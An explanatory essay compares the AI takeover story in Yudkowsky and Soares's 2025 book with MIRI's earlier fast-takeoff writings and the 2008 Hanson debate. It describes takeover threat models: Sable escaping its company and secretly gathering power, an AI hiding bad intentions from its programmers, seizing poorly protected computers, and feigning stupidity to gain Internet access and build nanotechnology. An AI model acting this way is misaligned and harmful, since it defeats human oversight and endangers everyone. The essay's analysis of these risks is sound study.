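# The AI takeover story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" compared with MIRI's earlier takeoff stories

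## The book, its authors and the terms needed to compare takeoff stories

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a popular book, published in September 2025, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people would kill everyone on Earth. In the middle part, they tell a story in which one such AI, Sable, takes over the world in about three years. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected an AI to make its great leap in ability within weeks or hours.

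### The authors and their institute

Yudkowsky originally wanted to build the smarter-than-human AI he now warns against. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's history page, the original goal was to speed up progress towards such AI. He assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided that this was wrong, and the institute began working on how to give such an AI goals that people could accept. In 2006 he began writing the long series of blog posts that led to the community site LessWrong. His best-known statements on the speed of AI progress come from these years, including those in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

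The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. Clara Collier's review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible*, gives the year as 2014, but MIRI's own announcement (2013) shows that this is wrong. Singularity University had just bought the institute's annual conference, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their names. Researchers had also told the institute that they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding name.

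For some years after that, MIRI worked mostly on mathematics relevant to AI goals. Its leaders grew more worried in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might be near. They tried a more engineering-heavy programme, but by 2020 they had lost confidence that their research would succeed in time. After the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, they moved much of their effort to addressing the public and governments. The book is part of that effort, so its audience differs from that of the early texts, which Yudkowsky wrote largely for people who might help build or fund a safe AI.

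Soares was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, as he recounts in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, a 2015 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He joined the staff in 2014, became executive director in 2015, and is now MIRI's president.

### The three parts of the book

The book is short, at 233 pages without the references, according to *Book Review*, a critical review in the AI newsletter *Transformer*. In Part I, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can reliably choose the goals of an AI made by present methods, that its goals will probably have no place for people, and that people would lose a conflict with it. Part II (chapters 7 to 9) tells the story of Sable, a successor to today's language models built by a company called Galvanic. Sable escapes the company's control and secretly gathers power until it no longer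 needs people.

Part III, "Facing the Challenge", opens with two chapters arguing that current plans for safe AI will fail, then proposes an international treaty to halt AI development. Under the treaty, inspectors would monitor any cluster of computers with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and publishing research into more efficient AI techniques would be illegal.

The book has a companion website. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers the whole core argument by itself and that the site answers questions chapter by chapter. Those answers are important for understanding the story, because in them the authors explain what they meant it to show and why they paced it as they did.

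### Takeoff, self-improvement and jumps

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. According to LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry, the later AI is also capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. A fast takeoff, also called a "hard takeoff" or "FOOM" in older texts, lasts hours to months. A gradual takeoff lasts years, and each system is only somewhat stronger than the last. A story can meet one of these two conditions without the other. For example, if a single new model is far stronger than its predecessor but then needs three years to take over the world, the takeoff is not gradual in this sense.

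Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves its own design and then uses the gain to improve it further. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the research group Forethought describes this as a chain in which one AI creates a second and the second creates a third.

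Writers differ over what counts as recursive self-improvement. The collection *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a 2014 definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an early version of an AI designs an improved version of itself. Yudkowsky's 2013 phrase, "returns on cognitive reinvestment", is broader because the AI's labour may go into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Forethought's usage is broader still and includes cases where humans do almost all of the work. An AI company whose models write some of its training software already qualifies under Forethought's usage, but not under a narrow definition that requires a program to edit itself unaided.

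An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in ability that many of these writers expect from recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement leads to runaway growth only if the gains do not shrink too quickly. Suppose a first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability. If each gain makes possible another half as large, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20. If each gain instead makes possible another 1.5 times as large, the gains run 10, 15, 22.5 and so on, and the tenth alone is about 384. The philosopher David Chalmers named one version of the required premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

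The toy numbers don't include the length of a round. Ten rounds take ten days if each redesign takes a day, and five years if each needs a six-month training run. An explosion could in principle be slow, although most people who use the word mean something quick. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, describes an explosion as very rapid and perhaps uncontrollable growth that starts at a discrete point. It distinguishes this from AIs overtaking people one capability after another.

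A sudden jump is a large gain in ability between one system and the next, whatever its cause. The usual term in the literature is "discontinuity". A jump can happen without self-improvement, since human researchers might find a method that makes their next model far more capable than the last. An AI might also improve itself in a thousand small steps, without any jump.

A jump in the technology is also easy to confuse with a surprise to the public. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, an answer on the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares offer the atomic bomb of August 1945 and ChatGPT as precedents for technological leaps. The bomb was a true jump, more than a thousand times as powerful as any earlier bomb, though the people who built it had expected it for years. ChatGPT is a weaker example because, although it astonished the public, its underlying model was close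 to models that OpenAI had already made available to programmers.

A superintelligence is an AI better than all humans at nearly every mental task, though this definition also varies between sources. The definition in an older introduction, *Superintelligence FAQ*, requires only a mind much more intelligent than any human, whereas Collier, summarising MIRI's view, describes a single AI that exceeds all humans collectively. The difference affects whether a takeover is possible, since an AI that outdoes every individual scientist might still lose to several billion people with armies and power stations.

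Alignment means making an AI's goals match what its makers intend. Yudkowsky earlier called this the "Friendly AI" problem. He and Soares illustrate the difficulty with human evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness that led them to calories, but people then invented sweeteners without calories. They expect training to go wrong in a similar way and give an AI preferences that nobody intended.

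### How companies make a language model

In the early stories people wrote the AI's program by hand. A language model is instead a neural network, an enormous calculation whose results depend on many billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, software gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word or word-fragment that might come next. The software then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the correct next word more probable, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. This is called gradient descent. After trillions of words the network has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming, and the company trains it further on good answers and people's ratings until it behaves like an assistant. Engineers design the procedure, but the resulting skill is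 in the weights, and they can understand only a little of what is stored there. The book describes such AIs as "grown, not crafted".

A reasoning model goes through another kind of training. The company gives it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and lets it write out long chains of intermediate steps. The company then adjusts the weights to favour the chains that led to correct answers. The finished model works for longer before it answers and gets more answers right. Its ability therefore depends on how much computing power it uses to answer, as well as on how much went into training.

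Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable, the AI in their story, an invented technique called parallel scaling, which makes it think better the more machines it runs on at once. They also let it reason in raw numbers instead of words. The video channel AI in Context, which retold the story in a 40-minute film, counts this among several abilities that the most powerful models of the time lacked but could plausibly gain within a few years.

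This changes what self-improvement could mean. A language model would gain little by editing its own program code, because that code is mostly instructions for multiplying the weights. To become much more capable, it would have to change the weights through further training, help design a successor, or get more machines.

### Forecasts, illustrations and arguments

Texts about takeoff make different kinds of claims, and ignoring the differences leads to mistaken comparisons. A forecast gives a date or a likelihood for what will happen, so events can count against it. An illustrative story shows one way things could go, so a wrong detail doesn't refute it, but an impossible essential step undermines it. An argument draws a conclusion from premises, and a reader tests it by testing the premises.

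In 2008, Yudkowsky forecast that AI's rise in ability would likely take weeks or hours. He and Soares claim much less about the course of the Sable story. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the companion site, they write that each detail in a story about the future is another chance for it to be wrong. They set theirs close to the present because that made it easier to write, and say they are uncertain whether such events will happen soon. They also sketch other openings. In one, AI progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, no breakthrough ever comes. AIs slowly spread through the economy, and on an ordinary Tuesday the world passes the point at which they could push humanity aside if they acted together. They conclude that "the arguments in Part I are what ultimately carry the case".

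The authors also chose the pace for the reader's sake. They wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, among plausible scenarios", and they call it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have got a superintelligence by telling Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story would then have gone almost straight from the start of chapter 7 to chapter 9. The contrast between weeks and three years is therefore poor evidence that the authors now expect a slower takeoff, because the first figure was a forecast and the second was a storytelling choice.

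They are more confident in the ending, which they call their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible" in the list of questions on Part II. They reason that an endpoint can be predictable even when the route is not, provided that nearly all routes lead to it. They call this kind of prediction an easy call. Support for the claim that nearly all routes lead there has to come from the argument in Part I, because one story cannot establish it.

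A story offered as an illustration can still be criticised. In his review of the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that the scenario is only an example, but complains that parallel scaling is an unjustified assumption that tilts the plot towards MIRI's expectations.

### Seven questions for every story

Takeoff stories differ in too many details for "faster" and "slower" to describe the differences well. The following questions apply to every story, whatever kind of claim its author is making.

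- What system does the story start from? It may be a program that people wrote, or a network that they trained.
- What sets off the growth? An AI might rewrite itself, but a new training method or a large increase in computing power could also do it.
- How long does it take, and when does the clock start? In the book Sable spends most of the story deliberately holding back from full superintelligence, so the time to takeover and the time of the steepest growth are very different lengths.
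- How many AIs matter? Yudkowsky and Soares tell of only one AI as smart as Sable. Collier contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by another group of forecasters, in which several competing AIs become more capable over a period of years.
- What warning do people get, and could they use it? The answer depends partly on how competent the author makes them. Galvanic is fairly careful, by the authors' account, in order to give Sable a challenge.
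- How does the AI gain physical power? A mind on a computer needs hands of some sort, whether those are persuaded humans, robot factories or molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom that could copy themselves and make almost anything.
- How does it end? Human extinction is the usual answer, but an AI may kill people on purpose or as a side effect of its industry, and it may do so before or after it has become a superintelligence.

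## The early stories, 1996 to 2008: a program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's first takeoff story was about computer chips. In the 1990s he asked what would happen to the eighteen-month doubling of computing power once computers were doing the research. If the researchers are programs that think twice as fast after each doubling, the first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on. These periods add up to three years, so on paper computing power grows without limit as the three-year mark approaches. He quoted this argument again in a December 2008 post, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), and called it horrifyingly naive, but he kept the underlying idea that a technology doing its own research creates a feedback loop that earlier history lacked.

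In the later stories, the AI improves itself by rewriting its own program. Suppose an AI retrieves its memories with a certain algorithm, and its programmers ask it to write a better one. This is ordinary programming, except that the AI itself runs on the old algorithm. It can install the new one, think better from then on, and use that improved thinking in the next redesign.

### A seed AI with good goals

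Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out a design for the goals of a seed AI, a program written to improve itself. He argued that the design should allow for a faster takeoff than a cautious forecaster would assume, and compared the problem to planning a toll bridge. Someone forecasting the bridge's income should cautiously assume half the expected traffic, but its engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster would assume that an AI needs months or years, and human help, to pass human level, while a cautious designer should assume that it reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours, without help, and has its own molecular nanotechnology.

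He added that he pictured an "ultrarapid takeoff" because he thought it "actually the most likely scenario". So seven years before the debate with Hanson, he was already forecasting a takeoff in weeks or hours, not just assuming one as a safety margin.

His default case had a single AI, which would become superintelligent and then develop nanotechnology as fast as the physical steps allowed, giving it nearly absolute physical power over the world. He expected it to run, at least at first, on conventional computers with several identical processors. He also refused to count on a useful warning. Futurists took comfort in the thought that somebody could always shut down a faulty first version, but he required the first version to have no errors that its makers couldn't recover from.

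If the design worked, the AI would become a "Transition Guide" that developed dangerous technologies safely on humanity's behalf. It might then become a "Sysop", a superintelligence that manages all the matter in human space roughly as an operating system manages a computer. The Sysop would make it impossible to kill or hurt anyone without their permission. So in 2001 the institute hoped for a kind of takeover, and the danger was that an AI with the wrong goals would carry it out.

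Extinction comes up in an objection from an imagined sceptic. In it, an AI told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who hears this scenario recognises it as unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement might avoid it without a special rule.

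### From ordered proteins to nanotechnology

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky's chapter for the academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes how an AI could gain physical power. Both the chapter and his 2006 draft open with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

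The AI learns to design proteins that fold into useful shapes and has existing laboratories make them to order. The proteins yield a primitive molecular machine, which builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week from the moment the AI could predict how proteins fold. The week covers only the physical step, not the time the AI took to become that capable. Much of the week would be spent waiting for laboratories and couriers, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten that wait.

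The example starts with an AI that is already far more intelligent than people, so it leaves open who built the AI, on what hardware, and whether anyone saw it coming. It is an illustration, and Yudkowsky listed several other possible shortcuts and admitted that he wasn't smart enough to know which would work. He compared the AI to an intruder who combines small security flaws to gain control of a whole computer, and who tries another way in when one is blocked. Showing that the protein route fails would therefore not refute his general claim.

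### Three days for the aliens

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story in which humanity plays the part of the AI. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The changes stop after about six weeks, when people have received some four million bits, and start again ten years later. Physicists gradually work out that each batch is a picture of a universe with five dimensions of space, and they infer how things move there from the differences between pictures. Thousands of years later, people realise that the creatures in the pictures are trying to teach them the word for "rock".

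People conclude that the aliens are running our universe as a simulation and aren't very bright. The humans pretend to be stupid and persuade the aliens to give them Internet access. They read the aliens' physics papers, solve the local equivalent of protein folding, and pay an alien to mix some vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles into nanomachines, which build better ones. About three days have passed for the aliens since they began speaking to humanity, and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans have been thinking some 60 billion times as fast. The aliens never suspect anything. The story ends once the nanomachines work, before readers learn what happens to the aliens.

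The story's stated moral is about how much a mind can learn from evidence. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one hypothesis by the third frame. Each bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis in a million, and a single webcam picture contains far more than twenty. This limits what a mind can learn from little data, but human scientists are nowhere near the limit.

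As Yudkowsky acknowledged, however, this limit describes an ideal reasoner with infinite computing power, which no real machine has. The humans in the story don't rely on thought alone, either. Later pictures rule out one of their two main theories and force a major revision of the physics they had built on the other, and the humans also learn a great deal from experiments the aliens have already done. The story can't settle the factual question of how far fast thinking can replace experiments.

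No one in *That Alien Message* rewrites themselves either. Whenever people try to build a powerful AI, the hardware melts. Yudkowsky says he needed this to keep humans in the story. Humanity wins through speed, numbers and better use of evidence, which makes the story a parable about what a very large advantage in thinking would allow. It gives no date or probability, and doesn't address how quickly such an advantage would arise.

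### "Weeks or hours": the forecast of December 2008

The best-known forecast comes from "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008 in his debate with Hanson. He thought that a rapid increase in AI capability within a single project was likely at some point, taking "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The result, which he called "FOOM", would be an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades. It would again act on the physical world by ordering custom proteins over the Internet, with a 72-hour turnaround.

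Ten days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he listed his positions without arguing for them, and he was more flexible about speed. He still expected a takeoff that people would call fast, but wrote that one lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". He pointed out that a processor running at two gigahertz performs about 10^15 steps one after another in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and called the whole range a narrow window. This is a reason to doubt that a takeoff must last decades, but not a reason to expect one to last a week rather than two years.

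Yudkowsky also expected years of ordinary development before the weeks or hours of rapid growth. Hanson had summarised Yudkowsky's view as an AI that grows within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that it would take "some number of years" to bring the AI to a critical point, which would come when it could do AI theory as well as a human researcher, or probably well before that. From there its ability would grow by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it had nanotechnology, and further afterwards.

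One of the December posts, "Hard Takeoff", describes an AI on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that the changes it has planned will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly protected computers across the Internet, or rents machines legally, and gets ten thousand times the computing power. Even if this makes its work only ten times faster, the fifty years shrink to five. Every later improvement to the program also runs on all the new machines, so it speeds up the work by more than it would have before. The extra hardware triggers the speedup, but it matters so much only because the AI is already improving itself.

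Hanson wrote that if the slower, two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. A reader commenting under *What I Think, If Not Why* added that a project might not need much secrecy, because an AI whose growth keeps accelerating would look like ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, for most of the two years and become impressive only shortly before it was too late to stop it.

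In another reply in the same comments, apparently his own, Yudkowsky gives only a small probability that the first AI to "go FOOM" would be one that nobody designed for self-improvement, because several groups already wanted to cause a takeoff deliberately. In the early stories, then, the dangerous AI comes from people trying to build a self-improving AI, and only its goals are a mistake.

### The brain in a box in a basement

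The phrase people now use for this whole picture came later. In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street, where Yudkowsky said he usually imagined a scenario that "someone else once termed" a brain in a box in a basement. He said he loved the phrase, so he stole it. He didn't name the person, and who first used it remains unknown.

He described an AI team much like the hopeful small teams of the time. Its members combine deep new insights of their own with other scientists' published work, and work in their basement for a while. Their AI becomes smart enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes describes the same scenario, in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes still defends much of this picture.

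The table compares the three fullest early stories. The protein chapter is missing because it covers only the physical step.

| | *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) | *That Alien Message* (2008) | The debate posts (December 2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Forecast, also a design assumption | Parable | Forecast |
| Makers | Programmers of one seed AI | Aliens running a simulation | A small group of programmers who also teach the AI |
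| Hardware | Ordinary computers with several processors | Alien computers far beyond ours | Perhaps a desktop; a thousand processors in one example |
| Trigger | The AI redesigns itself | Speed and better reasoning, with no redesign | The AI redesigns itself, possibly after gaining hardware |
| Duration | Weeks or hours | Three alien days | Weeks or hours from a critical point; two years would also do |
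| Warning | None that people can rely on | None noticed | Possibly none, if the project stays secret |
| Physical route | Nanotechnology | Ordered proteins, then nanotechnology | Ordered proteins, then nanotechnology |
| Ending | A benevolent guardian, or disaster | Open | By default, an AI with the wrong goals permanently in charge |

### Intelligence as something people write

Outside the parable, these stories assume that programmers write the AI's mind, though not everything it knows. In "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky described intelligence as the ability to learn many things and criticised Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common sense by entering facts one by one. His AI would learn first from a small group of programmers and later from a huge pool of electronic data. People would have to write the learning procedure, for example how to look for causes behind what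 the AI observes. He called this "architecture" and thought it depended mostly on deep insights.

The belief that the scarce ingredient is an insight explains much of the early stories' setting, since a few people can have an insight without a large company or an unusual computer. Yudkowsky suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's would fit on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, but said he had no real numbers behind this estimate. He reasoned that brain cells fire only about a hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A well-written program on fast chips could work through its steps one after another and might need less computing power in total. If intelligence instead needs vast amounts of computing during training, a small team with cheap hardware would no longer be enough, and a project would be much harder to hide.

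Yudkowsky did consider neural networks in 2001, in a list of assumptions that a careful designer should not rely on. One was that the AI would consist of "self-opaque neural nets", which can't inspect their own workings. This assumption was optimistic because such an AI would lack the skill to rewrite its goals or resist its programmers' changes, and its training would persist. He told designers to prepare for an AI that understands its goal system and can change any part of it. Another optimistic assumption was that people could read the AI's thoughts and confirm that it was friendly. The cautious assumption was that people couldn't read its thoughts, and that it would probably succeed if it tried to hide bad intentions. He doubted whether a designer could count on a network staying unable to rewrite itself, not whether networks could become intelligent.

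### Goals that survive a rewrite

A program that replaces its own parts might replace its goals too. The early texts assume that careful programmers could build an AI that kept its goals, not that every AI would keep them automatically.

In 2001 Yudkowsky divided the task of building a friendly AI into three parts. The AI needs the right content to make a given decision well, and a way of acquiring more content so that it can learn what people value. It also needs a structure that makes it want to learn this, which he considered the problem unique to friendly AI. With that structure, the AI would correct its programmers' mistakes, much as a person taught some bad rules may later recognize them as bad. He wanted the AI's goals to survive programming errors, bits flipped by radiation, and drastic changes in how the AI thinks. He didn't expect it to be very hard to protect the goals from such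 errors once the AI was writing its own code. But he doubted that any programming or training could give lasting goals to a system that was too stupid when its takeoff began.

By December 2008 Yudkowsky treated failure as the default. In his scenario, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Each change makes it more capable, but some also shift what it wants. Eventually it is smart enough to change itself with a guarantee that its goals stay the same, and from then on they are fixed at whatever they have drifted to. An AI would have a reason to do this without being asked, because it judges a planned rewrite by its current goals, and a successor with different goals would usually serve them badly.

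The success he hoped for required a guarantee, from the first change onwards, that the AI's goals would survive a billion changes in a row. Ordinary testing could not provide it. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that at least one of the billion would do so is about 63 per cent. He therefore wanted something closer to a mathematical proof about the rule the AI uses to choose its actions.

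Both outcomes depend on an AI that understands its own design well enough to know how a change will affect its goals. That is plausible for a program whose programmers understood each part when they wrote it. An AI built from the opaque networks on his 2001 list might become very capable while neither it nor its makers could read its goals.

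## Why the early stories ran in hours or weeks: the argument of 2008 and 2013

An AI that can rewrite itself might find one useful change and then get stuck, or improve for decades at the pace of an ordinary research field. In "Hard Takeoff", posted on 2 December 2008, one day after his forecast of "weeks or hours", Yudkowsky gave his main reasons for expecting much faster improvement. The post was part of his debate with Hanson, who accepted that machine intelligence could speed up the whole economy enormously but doubted that one AI would leave everyone else behind. Hanson put the chance of a single hand-written AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky would put it at over 10 per cent.

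### A loop closed on itself

The argument starts from history. Natural selection improved brains over millions of years, but the brains did almost nothing to improve natural selection. Human brains then produced science and technology at an accelerating rate while staying much the same. In both cases the underlying process, first selection and then the brain, worked at a roughly constant rate while its products accumulated. An AI that rewrites its own way of thinking would have no such constant process, because one of its products would be a better thinker.

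Yudkowsky compared the difference to spending or reinvesting the income from a bond. If an investor spends it, total earnings after t years are y = m·t, where m is the yearly payment, and the graph is a straight line. If the investor uses every payment to buy more bonds, the equation becomes dy/dt = m·y, where dy/dt is the speed at which y grows and m is now the interest rate. The larger y is, the faster it grows. The solution is compound interest, y = e^(m·t) for a starting value of 1. With a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, someone who spends the payments has received $25,000 after fifty years and still has the bond, while someone who reinvests them at the same 5 per cent has about $115,000.

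A program that can improve itself won't necessarily improve much, as Yudkowsky showed with two examples. An optimising compiler, which turns code into faster machine instructions, can process its own code and become perhaps 50 per cent faster, but a second pass makes it no faster. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then ran out of them. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement would nearly always either die out like this or explode. A smooth takeoff would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the soft-takeoff "keyhole".

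A toy calculation, which is not Yudkowsky's, makes the claim easier to judge. Suppose an AI's ability y starts at 1 and grows according to dy/dt = y^k, where k measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. If k is 1, ability grows like compound interest, and every doubling takes the same time. If k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if k is above 1, each takes less time.

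| k | y at t = 1 | y at t = 1.9 | Time until y = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 38 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 1.9 |

With k = 1.5, y goes to infinity at t = 2. Steady exponential growth requires k to be exactly 1, and any other value eventually produces a very different curve, so the keyhole idea is partly right. But the curve for k = 0.5 keeps growing and reaches the same values later, so growth slower than exponential is not failure. The table also has no units of time, so the explosive curve could reach 400 in about two days or in about two centuries.

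Yudkowsky expected an AI's ability to stay finite because physics limits what a given amount of hardware can do, though he thought those limits were far above human brains. He stuck to "qualitative predictions" because he didn't believe that equations like these could predict the course of a takeoff. He expected real development to include bottlenecks, windfalls and sudden insights, and the feedback to magnify each of them.

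Readers questioned Yudkowsky's timescale in the comments under "Hard Takeoff". One asked how he could allow a takeoff of an hour or a day but rule out six months if he couldn't make quantitative predictions. Another pointed out that the rate m in dy/dt = m·y can take any value, and that no particular value separates fast from slow. Under this equation, growing a million-fold takes about twenty doublings, or twenty days if ability doubles daily and twenty years if it doubles yearly.

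Yudkowsky replied to the first reader that predicting an asteroid's exact path is hard, but one can still estimate the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth, and conclude that it will probably miss. Most places in the universe are far too hot or too cold for people, and he thought most possible speeds of AI growth were likewise far too slow or too fast for us. He predicted only that AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole".

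How narrow that keyhole is depends on the range of speeds one starts with. Suppose that a takeoff could last anything from an hour to a century, and that each tenfold range of durations within those limits is equally likely. The chance that it lasts between a year and a century is then about one in three. If the limits are instead one second and a million years, the chance falls to about 15 per cent. The equation does not determine which limits to choose. So the second reader was right that it gives no reason to expect weeks rather than decades, and Yudkowsky needed separate reasons to expect a high rate.

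### How strong the feedback has to be

One possible reason for the speed is that feedback in an AI would be much stronger than anything in today's economy. A reader had argued that chip designers already use computers, so progress in chips already feeds on itself. In "Sustained Strong Recursion", a post of 5 December, Yudkowsky proposed testing this by asking how much progress would change if Intel's engineers had only the computers of 1998, or had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that chips would double in power every nineteen months with the older computers and every seventeen with the newer ones, instead of every eighteen, which would mean that the feedback exists but is weak.

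He then imagined that the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed. On chips 64 times as fast, they would do everything 64 times as fast, including designing the next chips. The equation for this case is dy/dt = e^y, where y is the time the engineers have experienced, and on paper it again reaches infinity at a finite date. If they already thought 256 times as fast as people, an obstacle that held them up for ten years of their own time would delay them by only two weeks of ordinary time. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic, partly because it assumed that the robots the engineers need for physical work would speed up as fast as the chips. He used it only to show how much more engineers would gain from running on faster computers than from using them.

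Hanson replied that loops in which one kind of growth helps another are common. Larger populations contain more inventors, and cheaper transport allows more specialised industries, some of which improve transport. Usually dozens of factors change together, with several such loops among them, producing steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A modeller can get a runaway from two factors that speed each other up only by leaving out everything that slows them down.

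He made the same point with an imaginary start-up. Its founders study many models of future demand and find that nearly all predict either very slow or very fast growth. They conclude that even a tiny chance of fast growth makes the company a wonderful investment. Investors rightly ignore this argument, because few million-dollar investments ever return billions, no matter how many models predict it. Yudkowsky answered that some companies do grow this way, so no universal law rules it out. He added that many causes of diminishing returns in an economy, such as bad incentives and regulation, wouldn't affect a single mind. Hanson named one that would, which is that people make the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky's two programs support Hanson on this point, since both ran out of easy improvements almost at once.

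### Other sources of a sudden jump

Yudkowsky thought that several things besides self-improvement could each cause a jump, and that a fast takeoff would need only one of them.

One reason was a possible threshold in the design of minds. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our DNA and their brains have much the same anatomy, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky said that this "lightly suggests" a point at which a few last changes make a mind far more powerful. He acknowledged that the two lines separated long enough ago for many changes to accumulate, so there may have been no single decisive one. He also granted that the difference might lie partly in motivation, such as greater curiosity, and that none of this need apply to minds that programmers build. Elsewhere in the debate he argued that evolution had not met diminishing returns on the way to humans, citing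 as evidence that our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times. Hanson thought this evidence far from sufficient.

Another is the moment when the AI comes to understand AI theory. Yudkowsky distinguished between an AI that can edit its own code and one that can write a better edition of the standard university textbook on AI. He expected the real explosion when an AI gained the second ability, which he guessed would happen at about the time it could handle whatever humans can handle. One reader noticed that if people have to push the AI up to that level skill by skill, they may have years of warning as they watch it improve before the explosion begins.

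This second source depends on there being powerful insights to find, and Hanson considered that the crux. He had seen AI researchers recombine a few old ideas many times, but he had not seen many breakthroughs come close together. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

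Yudkowsky had much more faith in insight. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a post of 7 December, he recalled being asked whether he was using neural networks and answering "I think emphatically not". He then listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as powerful as a brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He conceded that two of the others, copying a human brain and simulating evolution, would eventually work with enough resources, but he made no such concession for the neural networks.

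Another source of jumps is hardware that people own but don't know how to use well. Brain cells fire so slowly that anything a person does in one second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps, while a 2008 processor could perform two billion. Yudkowsky suspected that the right program would let a medium-sized group of computers think much faster than any human. If so, high-grade thought would suddenly go from the speed of neurons to the speed of chips when someone discovered that program. One reader agreed, but another called this false, arguing that the brain computes with billions of cells in parallel and doesn't need greater speed. Nobody in the debate had a measurement that could settle the question.

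The AI may also get more hardware, as in Yudkowsky's example of the thousand processors. There he assumed that 10,000 times the computing power would make the AI ten times as fast, a guess that fell between two patterns in chess. Programs like Deep Blue, which searched enormous numbers of positions and beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, need many times more computing power for each further step in strength. People seem to improve in proportion to the time they spend studying. The result is sensitive to his guess. If he had assumed only a doubling in speed, the AI's fifty years of work would still take twenty-five, and the jump would depend on what it discovered in the meantime.

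He thought the possible speed of such an expansion mattered more than the exact numbers. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over roughly five million years, while a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

### One large mind or many small ones

Yudkowsky thought extra computing power was far more valuable for making one AI bigger than for running more copies of it, which is partly why his stories centre on a single AI. Four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human, but they can't do a human's work. He argued similarly that a thousand researchers could read every paper in their field between them, but would have to share what they learned in words, which carry little information per minute. One enormous mind that had read everything could connect any two results directly, as a person connects two of their own memories.

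He warned that adding people, adding time and improving a mind's design have different effects. Ten thousand researchers working for one year can't do what a hundred researchers do in a hundred years, because each generation of ideas has to build on the last. A chimpanzee also couldn't do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five.

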